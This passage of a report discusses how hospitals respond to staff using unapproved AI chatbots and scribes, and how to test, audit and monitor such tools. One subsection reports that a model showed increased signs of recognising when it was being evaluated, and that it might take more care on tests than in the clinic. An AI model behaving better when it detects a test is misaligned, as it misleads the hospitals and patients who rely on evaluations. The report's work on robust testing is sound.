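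Many more hospitals now face this choice. On 3 December 2026 the company announced that any US hospital could connect OpenEvidence to its electronic records free of charge (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the offer extends to smaller practices and includes a business associate agreement with the institution. The offer could therefore remove MaineHealth's obstacle if the terms are acceptable.

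But a hospital that signs the agreement approves previously unapproved use without necessarily learning anything new about the tool's errors. The connection to the record also changes what the model receives. Pennic reports that six months after launch at Cedars-Sinai, over 60% of queries drew on the patient's record. That could help with questions that lack a key fact, but it also gives the model more to misread. Studies of the tool that used only typed questions can't show how well it reads a record, so somebody still has to test that, even if the tool is free.

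### Four ways to respond

Hospitals can ban and block a tool, permit it for work that involves no patient data, replace it with an approved equivalent, or invite staff to declare what they use and assure them they won't be punished for it.

| Response | Main cost | What the hospital can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and block | Little to set up, but constant updating; clinicians lose a tool that may help patients | Attempts to reach blocked sites; nothing on personal phones |
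| Permit without patient data | Little beyond guidance and reminders | Visits from hospital computers, but not usually what staff type |
| Replace | Assessment, contract, integration and often a licence fee | Use of the approved tool, if the contract provides for it |
| Declare and assess | Staff time to review everything people declare | Potentially all tools, including those on phones, if staff trust the promise |

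There is little evidence that any of these measures changes behaviour. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* examines how those three factors relate to nurses' use of generative AI. It argues that without them the risks shift from the institution to the individual nurse, who has to judge accuracy, protect patients' information and answer for the result alone. That is a good reason to have a policy, but a correlation can't show that a policy changed what nurses do, because those who already use AI may be more likely to look up the rules.

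### Bans and blocks

The best argument for a ban is that some mistakes are too serious to rely on guidance to prevent them. OVIC made this argument about child protection and ordered the Victorian department to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from November 2024 until 5 November 2026. The department also had to scan regularly for new tools to block. It is hard to block the technology without also blocking the web. For example, the list left out AI features built into common search engines.

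OVIC also required four reports on how well these controls worked, the last due in September 2026. The reports would be unusually good evidence, but they don't seem to be public.

New Zealand's experience suggests that a ban alone isn't enough. *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health* (McBeth, 2023) reports that the national health service, Health New Zealand (Te Whatu Ora in Māori), told staff in September 2023 not to use tools such as ChatGPT for clinical decisions, patient advice or documentation. In a staff poster, the service described its data as *taonga*, or treasure, and told staff not to feed it to AI.

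A senior manager later sent a memo to mental health and addiction staff in the Rotorua Lakes district, threatening disciplinary action if they used free tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to write patient notes. The memo suggests that the ban had not worked. In its statement *Threats Won't Fix Health NZ's AI Problem, Investment Will*, the Public Service Association, the workers' union, blames heavy workloads and asks why staff are turning to free tools. The union exists to defend its members, but its explanation fits what clinicians elsewhere say about saving time.

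A block can also look more successful than it is. Suppose 300 staff use a chatbot on hospital computers, and after a block 100 stop and 200 switch to their phones. A hospital that counted only connections from its own computers would conclude that all 300 had stopped, three times the actual number. Anonymous surveys before and after the block would give a better estimate. Blocks still protect against careless use on shared computers, and they make it hard for anyone to claim they didn't know the rule.

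### Permission without patient data

Health New Zealand used to tell staff not to enter any patient data into generative AI tools. Its *Generative AI and Large Language Models* now applies that rule only to unapproved tools. Staff still mustn't use language models for clinical decisions or personalised advice to patients. For other work, they must check the output and acknowledge that they used AI.

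Rules like these are inexpensive and allow harmless uses, such as drafting a rota, but deciding what counts as patient data is difficult. Scassa explains that in Ontario, a doctor must remove names, identity numbers and anything else that could foreseeably identify the patient in combination with other information. For a patient with a rare disease in a small town, that might include the disease. A cautious doctor may delete so much that the model answers a question about a simpler case than the patient's.

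OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) treats personal information that a tool generates as newly collected information, so privacy duties apply to the tool's outputs as well as its inputs.

A rule that covers only data also permits some dangerous questions. A clinician can ask for a drug's maximum daily dose without entering any patient information, and a wrong answer can injure a patient. MaineHealth's warning page has one advantage over a policy document because staff see it just before they use the tool. No hospital appears to have published a before-and-after comparison that would show whether staff obey such a warning.

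### Approved replacements

Giving staff an approved replacement addresses the reason they sought out the tool. Health New Zealand's *Use of AI driven Clinical Documentation* describes Tuhi, a scribe app that the service developed with a New Zealand company in response to clinicians' enthusiasm and privacy concerns about overseas products. Health New Zealand has since endorsed a commercial scribe, Heidi, and three other suppliers whose products still had to complete privacy, security and contractual checks.

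The endorsement covers Heidi's enterprise version but not the free one, so a doctor who hears that "Heidi is approved" and downloads the free version at home may be breaking the rules. Hospitals could avoid some of this confusion by giving staff a link to the approved version instead of a brand name.

Questions can also remain about an approved tool. An assessment of Heidi stated that the vendor had not made clear where the model was located. When a member of the public raised this, Health New Zealand (2026) replied in May that it was in Sydney. The agency refused to release its register of AI systems because the register includes products still under consideration. That is a reasonable ground for withholding commercial details, but staff need to see which tools they may use and for what.

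The Cedars-Sinai figure of 60% suggests that clinicians will use features that a personal account can't offer. But the figure comes from the company and doesn't show whether clinicians used other chatbots less. Scassa warns that employees may stay with a tool they already know even when their organisation provides another. An approved tool is probably most likely to replace the one on a doctor's phone when it takes fewer clicks to use.

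Some rules also affect clinicians outside the organisation. The New Zealand College of Midwives' *AI in midwifery practice* (2025) warns that Health New Zealand's policy forbids employed staff from relying on clinical records generated by unapproved AI systems. Many New Zealand midwives work outside the hospitals and send their notes in when a woman is admitted. A hospital midwife who follows the rule strictly would have to ask how each set of notes was written, and might have to disregard the only record of the pregnancy. The rule does address the harm an unapproved tool can cause after the text leaves its user. A workable version would require the writer to label AI-drafted notes and the reader to confirm important facts, such as allergies, with the patient.

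### Declaring tools under an amnesty

The fourth response is to ask staff, over a fixed period of perhaps two months, to list the tools they use, what they use them for and whether they have entered patient data. The hospital would promise not to discipline anyone just for using a tool, though, as with incident reports, it couldn't promise to keep a privacy breach secret. It would then decide which tools to stop at once, which to allow with limits and which to assess or replace.

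Assessing every declared tool could overwhelm the staff responsible. Suppose 300 staff declare 40 tools, and five of those tools account for 240 of the declarations. The safety officer could assess those five first and ask staff to stop using the rest with patients until someone has assessed them. Tools that influence treatment should get priority even if few people use them. This process would produce a list of authorised systems and permitted uses. Ontario's privacy commissioner now expects health organisations to document both, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026).

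No hospital seems to have published the results of such an amnesty, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Health New Zealand has a similar rule for planned uses. It requires staff with ideas for using generative AI to contact its expert advisory group, partly so that the group can learn from them. But the rule doesn't promise protection to anyone who has already started.

How quickly a hospital responds would affect whether staff declare the tools they use. A doctor who declares a useful tool and waits nine months for an answer will probably not declare the next one. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a commentary from Boston Children's Hospital on the Swedish study, Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue that hospitals need to combine speed with transparent governance that involves the people affected.

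The four responses can be combined, but the order matters. If a hospital starts by blocking tools and threatening discipline, its logs become much less useful and staff become less willing to talk. It would learn more by first running an anonymous survey and an amnesty, then replacing the most popular tools, and only then blocking those it has good reason to fear. If a tool is leaking patient data or giving dangerous advice, however, the hospital should block it on the first day and explain why.

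## How to test and monitor a tool already in use

Once a hospital knows which AI tools its staff use, it can test each tool on a fixed set of cases with known right answers, which makes it easy to compare versions. It can also audit what the tool writes about real patients, which shows how well it works in a noisy clinic. NHS England tells hospitals to audit clinical documentation continually and to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, but it leaves the method to them.

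### Building a test set from local cases

The cardiology department could start by listing what it uses its scribe for, such as clinic letters, telephone reviews and letters written with its own heart failure template. It would then collect consultations of each type, remove identifying details and write down what a good letter for each one should contain.

Canvas Medical, an American supplier of record software, has done this on a large scale. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes 823 cases for testing the company's own scribe, 736 of them from real consultations. For each case, two clinicians separately read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes by different versions of the scribe, and picked the best and the worst. Each clinician then listed what the note should contain and weighted each item. An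 AI model scored the best and worst notes three times against the list. The team accepted the list only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

The clinicians typically spent 18 minutes on a case, according to a companion paper by Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. At that pace, one clinician would need 120 hours for 400 cases. The clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to turn into criteria, which is a drawback because errors in the plan are among the most dangerous.

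A hospital has good reason to build its answer key from transcripts, even though using its doctors' own letters would save time. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, though the study's standard was stricter than most clinicians would apply.

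Ordinary cases rarely reveal the failures that matter most, so the test set also needs probes, which are cases designed to provoke a particular failure. The mix below is an example.

| Type of case | Number | Example | Safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultation | 280 | A heart failure review in which the patient mentions a penicillin allergy in passing | The letter includes the allergy and adds nothing |
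| False premise | 40 | A request for a letter explaining why clopidogrel is safer than Plavix, a brand of the same drug | The tool points out that they are the same drug |
| Missing information | 40 | A telephone review, with no physical examination | The letter reports no examination findings |
| Request outside the tool's purpose | 40 | A request to suggest a cause for swollen ankles | The scribe declines |

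The telephone probe is based on a real failure. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that two of three commercial scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one of those consultations, the clinician had said aloud that an examination wasn't possible.

Complaints are another source of probes. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a way to break clinicians' complaints about scribe notes into criteria specific enough for an AI model to check. For example, a complaint that letters "miss the point" might become a check that each letter's first paragraph gives the reason for referral.

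### Scoring by severity and setting limits

A single quality rating can hide dangerous errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care. Three were rated "excellent" for their medical notes, even though all six omitted information.

UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, rated each error in AI-generated clinical notes from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for potentially serious and imminent harm. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), for example, failing to record a discussion of supplements scored 1, a made-up instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain scored 4, and leaving out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed scored 5.

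Physicians at UC Davis used their own judgement to score errors, so two of them could have scored the same error differently. Written definitions seem to help. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade severity without definitions, the models' agreement had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With definitions, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a different set of details.

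Before it sees any results, the hospital should decide what would make it stop using the tool, because a bad score from a popular scribe is easy to excuse. Drafts and signed letters need different limits. UC Davis physicians found seven errors of severity 5 in 356 drafts, or about one in every 51 drafts. Withdrawing the scribe after the first such error would have ended the pilot almost at once. A hospital could set a maximum rate of serious errors for drafts and investigate every one that reaches a signed letter. If its doctors catch 80% of serious errors, for example, a limit of 1% in signed letters would allow a rate of 5% in drafts.

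### Comparing versions before and after an update

Suppose the scribe's supplier announces a new model, and the hospital runs the same 400 cases through the old and new versions. Eighteen cases that used to pass now fail, and six that used to fail now pass. The other 376 have the same result with both versions, so they don't help show which is better.

If the update made no overall difference, each of the 24 changed cases would be equally likely to have become better or worse, like a coin toss. An exact paired test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction:

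p = 2 × P(6 or fewer heads in 24 tosses) = 2 × 190,051 ÷ 2^24 ≈ 0.02

A split this uneven would be unusual if the update were harmless, so the hospital has good reason to delay it. The output of chatbots and scribes varies from run to run, but this random variation doesn't bias the test because it should produce about as many new passes as new failures.

The hospital would learn much less if it used different cases each time. If 40 of 400 cases failed before the update and 52 of 400 new cases failed afterwards, the increase would also be 12, but the p-value would be about 0.18. Some of the difference could easily come from the second set being harder.

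Staff still need to read the failed outputs, whatever the p-value, because one missing allergy may matter more than 18 clumsy sentences. If a hospital tests 12 harmless updates a year and treats any p-value below 0.05 as an alarm, it has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^12).

This comparison requires stored results from the old version or access to both versions, which suppliers can provide. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an NHS trial of Tortus's scribe in which a software switch kept the product unchanged at every site throughout. A hospital could ask for the same switch in its contract and keep the old version until the new one had passed. It would also need to repeat the test on a schedule to catch unannounced updates.

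A new model can change a tool's performance substantially. The median score for Canvas Medical's scribe stayed at 83% to 84% through four versions with different instructions and structure, then rose to 95% in the version with newer models. A hospital that retested only after changes to the instructions would have missed this improvement, and would also miss a decline.

### Auditing live notes

UC Davis asked 31 physicians who had volunteered for a two-month pilot in 2024 to rate 20 of their own drafts each. Most rated fewer, and the team got ratings for 356 of the 7,545 drafts. Entering a rating typically took 38 seconds, so the method is quick enough for most hospitals to copy. Taylor and colleagues report that 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

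The physicians usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit and didn't compare it with a recording, so they could report only the omissions they remembered. UC Davis also plans to monitor how much of each draft its doctors change. A sudden rise in unedited notes would be a reason to look more closely, although the amount of editing can't show whether a doctor checked the draft. The vendor provided the figures, but could supply them for individual notes in only 960 cases.

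A stronger audit compares the note with the recording, if the hospital still has it. Suppliers often present deleting recordings as a benefit. TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report*, for example, advertises "Zero patient audio retained at rest".

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between privacy and auditing. The hospital would keep recordings for a short, fixed period with restricted access, check a sample and then permanently delete the audio. Auditors would choose cases at random within each level of clinical risk and add any case with a predefined warning sign. Patients could refuse without any effect on their care.

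Misrai and colleagues mainly want to audit doctors' reasoning, which makes some of their safeguards especially important. Staff who fear that an audit of the scribe will turn into an audit of their bedside manner may stop using the approved tool. The proposal would therefore keep these audits strictly separate from discipline and give clinicians a right to contest findings. It would also allow a verdict of "insufficient information", since a doctor may base a decision on something nobody said aloud. The proposal is a policy argument, not a trial, so it is unclear how many patients would agree.

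### How many clean notes are enough

Suppose auditors check n notes and find no serious errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately:

Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the hospital finds no serious errors in 400 notes, it can rule out a serious error rate above about 0.75%. To rule out a rate above 4 in 10,000, the break-even rate in the earlier economic example, it would need 3 ÷ 0.0004 = 7,500 notes with no serious errors. At ten minutes a note, the audit would take 1,250 hours. A department that checked 50 notes a month would need twelve and a half years, and the supplier would have changed the scribe many times by then.

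The calculation also assumes that auditors catch every serious error. If they catch only half, they need 15,000 notes with no detected serious errors to support the same upper bound. If they find one serious error among 7,500 notes, the upper bound rises to about 6 in 10,000.

Published audits can be far smaller. The outpatient trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, and the scribe's notes scored slightly higher on average than the clinicians'. Even if all 18 of the scribe's notes had been free of serious errors, the true rate of notes with serious errors could have been as high as 15%.

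A local audit is good at finding common faults, such as a template that often omits allergies, but it can't rule out rare but serious ones. A hospital that reports "no serious errors found" should give the number of notes it checked.

### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Ontario tested scribes centrally before approving them. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reveals what they found in the notes of the 20 vendors that won approval:

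- Nine scribes invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

All 20 scribes made at least one of these kinds of error. The evaluators had noticed the problems, but accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

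Vendors also produced the notes offline and sent them in. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording through the scribe several times and submitted the best result. A scribe that makes a serious error in half its runs has a 99.9% chance of producing at least one note without one in ten attempts. The auditor found no proof that anyone did this, but live tests would rule it out.

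Two recordings are also too few to compare products. A scribe that makes a serious error in one note in ten has an 81% chance of making none in two notes. This makes it more striking that every approved scribe made mistakes, although all were tested on the same two recordings, which may have been unusually hard.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It rejected the advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together were already appropriate. Minimum scores would probably help more than heavier weighting, because vendors couldn't make up for bad notes with points for having a local office. But Supply Ontario's response mentions minimum scores only as a way to emphasise security and privacy, so it isn't clear that they will cover accuracy.

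Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, dismissed the findings as old news about "2024-era scribes" in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He said that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes. He is right that the results don't show how today's scribes perform, but that is a reason to repeat the test. Ontario doctors who use scribes wrote in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the main problem was that the agency relied on vendors' reports about themselves without checking them.

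The auditor recommended learning from other countries and cited England's rule that scribes must be registered as Class I devices. The MHRA dropped that requirement for ordinary scribes eleven weeks after the auditor signed the report. Health care providers in Ontario can still buy scribes that aren't on the approved list.

### What the NHS has evaluated

The Great Ormond Street trial covered settings from a GP surgery to the London Ambulance Service. Observers timed clinicians before and after they started using the scribe, and staff and patients completed surveys. This was a serious attempt to measure the scribe's effect on care, but it tested a fixed version of the product, so it couldn't show how well the scribe would work after an update.

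In the separate national evaluation, Shand and Morris found that few studies measure safety and that studies don't even measure time the same way. The next phase will examine how hospitals introduce scribes, how staff and patients experience them, and whether the expected benefits appear. Their outline of this phase doesn't include comparing notes with recordings.

THIS Institute's *An interactive online community to guide the future of ambient voice technology* introduces AVID, a forum where NHS staff, policymakers and other non-commercial members can share experience and contribute to evaluations. The institute runs it independently, in partnership with the Health Foundation, a charity. AVID would be a good place for hospitals to exchange test cases and audit results, but it doesn't seem to have published a shared test set. NHS England has promised further guidance on evaluation and monitoring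 in 2026 and 2027.

### Using another model to mark the notes

A hospital can use an AI model to compare every note with its transcript, which would be impossible for its staff. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of research on this method, concludes that it is promising for routine monitoring at scale, but not as a replacement for clinicians' review.

The largest known weakness of model judges is that they often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, then tested eight ways of asking a model to judge them. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest this is because the open question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check.

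Rewording that question didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked better, but the best version still flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. Fox's company, Composo, sells AI evaluation tools, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary automated checks fail, but the team has released its test notes and prompts for others to try.

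Human auditors may have an advantage here. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. That also suggests doctors may not always find omissions harder to spot, although looking for planted errors differs from signing letters after a long clinic.

Automated error counts also depend heavily on the marking instructions. In their study of three scribes, Fox and colleagues had a model review 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. A supplier could make its scribe look far better by choosing a stricter definition of an error, so a hospital should ask for the instructions along with the score.

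A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors that survived its strict review, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the physician also judged that nine rejected candidate errors were real, so the strict count leaves out some real errors.

In Canvas Medical's study, a model's marking criteria and a clinician's ranked notes about as similarly as two clinicians' criteria did. In later versions, the rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.46 for a model and a clinician, and 0.38 to 0.43 for two clinicians. This offers limited reassurance, because at a correlation of 0.4 two rankings order only about 70% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Shah and colleagues point out that most notes had near-perfect scores by the later versions, which left little to distinguish them and lowered agreement between clinicians.

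Models do better with narrow questions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a model to judge a chatbot's answers, including whether they had echoed a clinician's suggestion. An experienced clinician checked the judgements, and at least 95% of the model's positive findings were right. A similar model could mark false-premise probes well. But *AI Consilium* warns that a model that matches physicians on one criterion may not match them on another, and recommends checking each separately. A hospital could have clinicians mark 100 notes without seeing the model's verdicts, then use the model only for the criteria on which its verdicts match theirs.

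### When a model recognises a test

Test results are less informative if a model behaves differently during tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, describes increased signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Nobody seems to have shown that this affects clinical notes, but a model that took more care with obvious test cases would look safer in the test than in the clinic.

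Made-up cases may be the easiest to recognise. Shah and colleagues report that clinicians who judged Canvas Medical's cases without knowing their origin identified 86% of the synthetic ones. The clues included polished language, perfect turn-taking and drugs that don't exist. A model could plausibly detect the same clues. Hospitals can reduce this risk by using real transcripts with the interruptions left in, and by putting a false premise in an otherwise ordinary case.

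Live audits avoid the problem of models recognising tests, because the model is doing its normal work. They also catch other faults that controlled tests can miss. The MHRA found in its Airlock programme that controlled settings often fail to reproduce real-world performance. For updates, *Ambient AI*, testing guidance from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends "shadow" runs, in which the new version drafts notes from real consultations alongside the current one. The new version's drafts stay out of the record until someone has compared the two sets.

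### Chatbots on personal accounts and small hospitals

Much of this programme depends on a supplier's cooperation, which a hospital doesn't have for a chatbot on a doctor's phone. The hospital can't delay an update, keep the old version or see a log of what the doctor asked. Even with commercial scribes, the version in use can be hard to identify. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three products they tested, so they could record only the dates.

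The hospital can still run its 400 cases through the same chatbot using an ordinary account, and save the answers with the date. It should use invented or properly anonymised patients, and test the website that staff use, because the version developers access through the API may have different instructions. If the hospital collects real questions during an amnesty, it can test several of the ways staff worded each one. These tests would show how the chatbot handles typical questions, but not what it told a particular doctor about a particular patient.

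A GP practice or small hospital may have nobody to do even this. It could start with 30 cases that test for the errors it fears most, such as missed allergies and wrong doses of blood thinners, and repeat them monthly. Passing all 30 would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, but a tool that fails several is clearly unsafe for that work.

### Sharing the work

Hospitals that use the same scribe don't all need to run the same tests. If a national team tested each of the 30 products on the NHS registry with 400 cases, the marking would take 2,000 hours at ten minutes a note. If 100 hospitals each tested one product with 400 cases, it would take about 6,700 hours in total, and they would probably use different standards. Hospitals would still have to test their own templates, but with far fewer cases.

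The national team would need to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, because developers could train on a published set. It could also test popular chatbots with clinicians' real questions and publish the results with the test dates, which would help small practices most.

Hospitals could study rare errors more easily by pooling their live audits. If 75 hospitals checked 100 notes each, they would have 7,500 to study, provided they used the same version of the scribe and the same definition of a serious error. Finding no serious errors would put an upper limit on the average rate across all 75, but one hospital with a badly written template could still have a much higher rate. Common methods are a useful start, and CHAI has published a guide to buying and monitoring scribes that any organisation can use with any vendor.

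Regulators could require suppliers of medical devices to provide version numbers and report failed tests, but in Great Britain they have no such power over suppliers of ordinary scribes. Buyers could write the same requirements into their contracts. The companies that train the underlying models are best placed to help because they know about changes first. If they gave scribe suppliers and hospitals a month's notice and kept the old model running until then, a hospital could finish its before-and-after test while still producing patients' letters with the version it had already checked.
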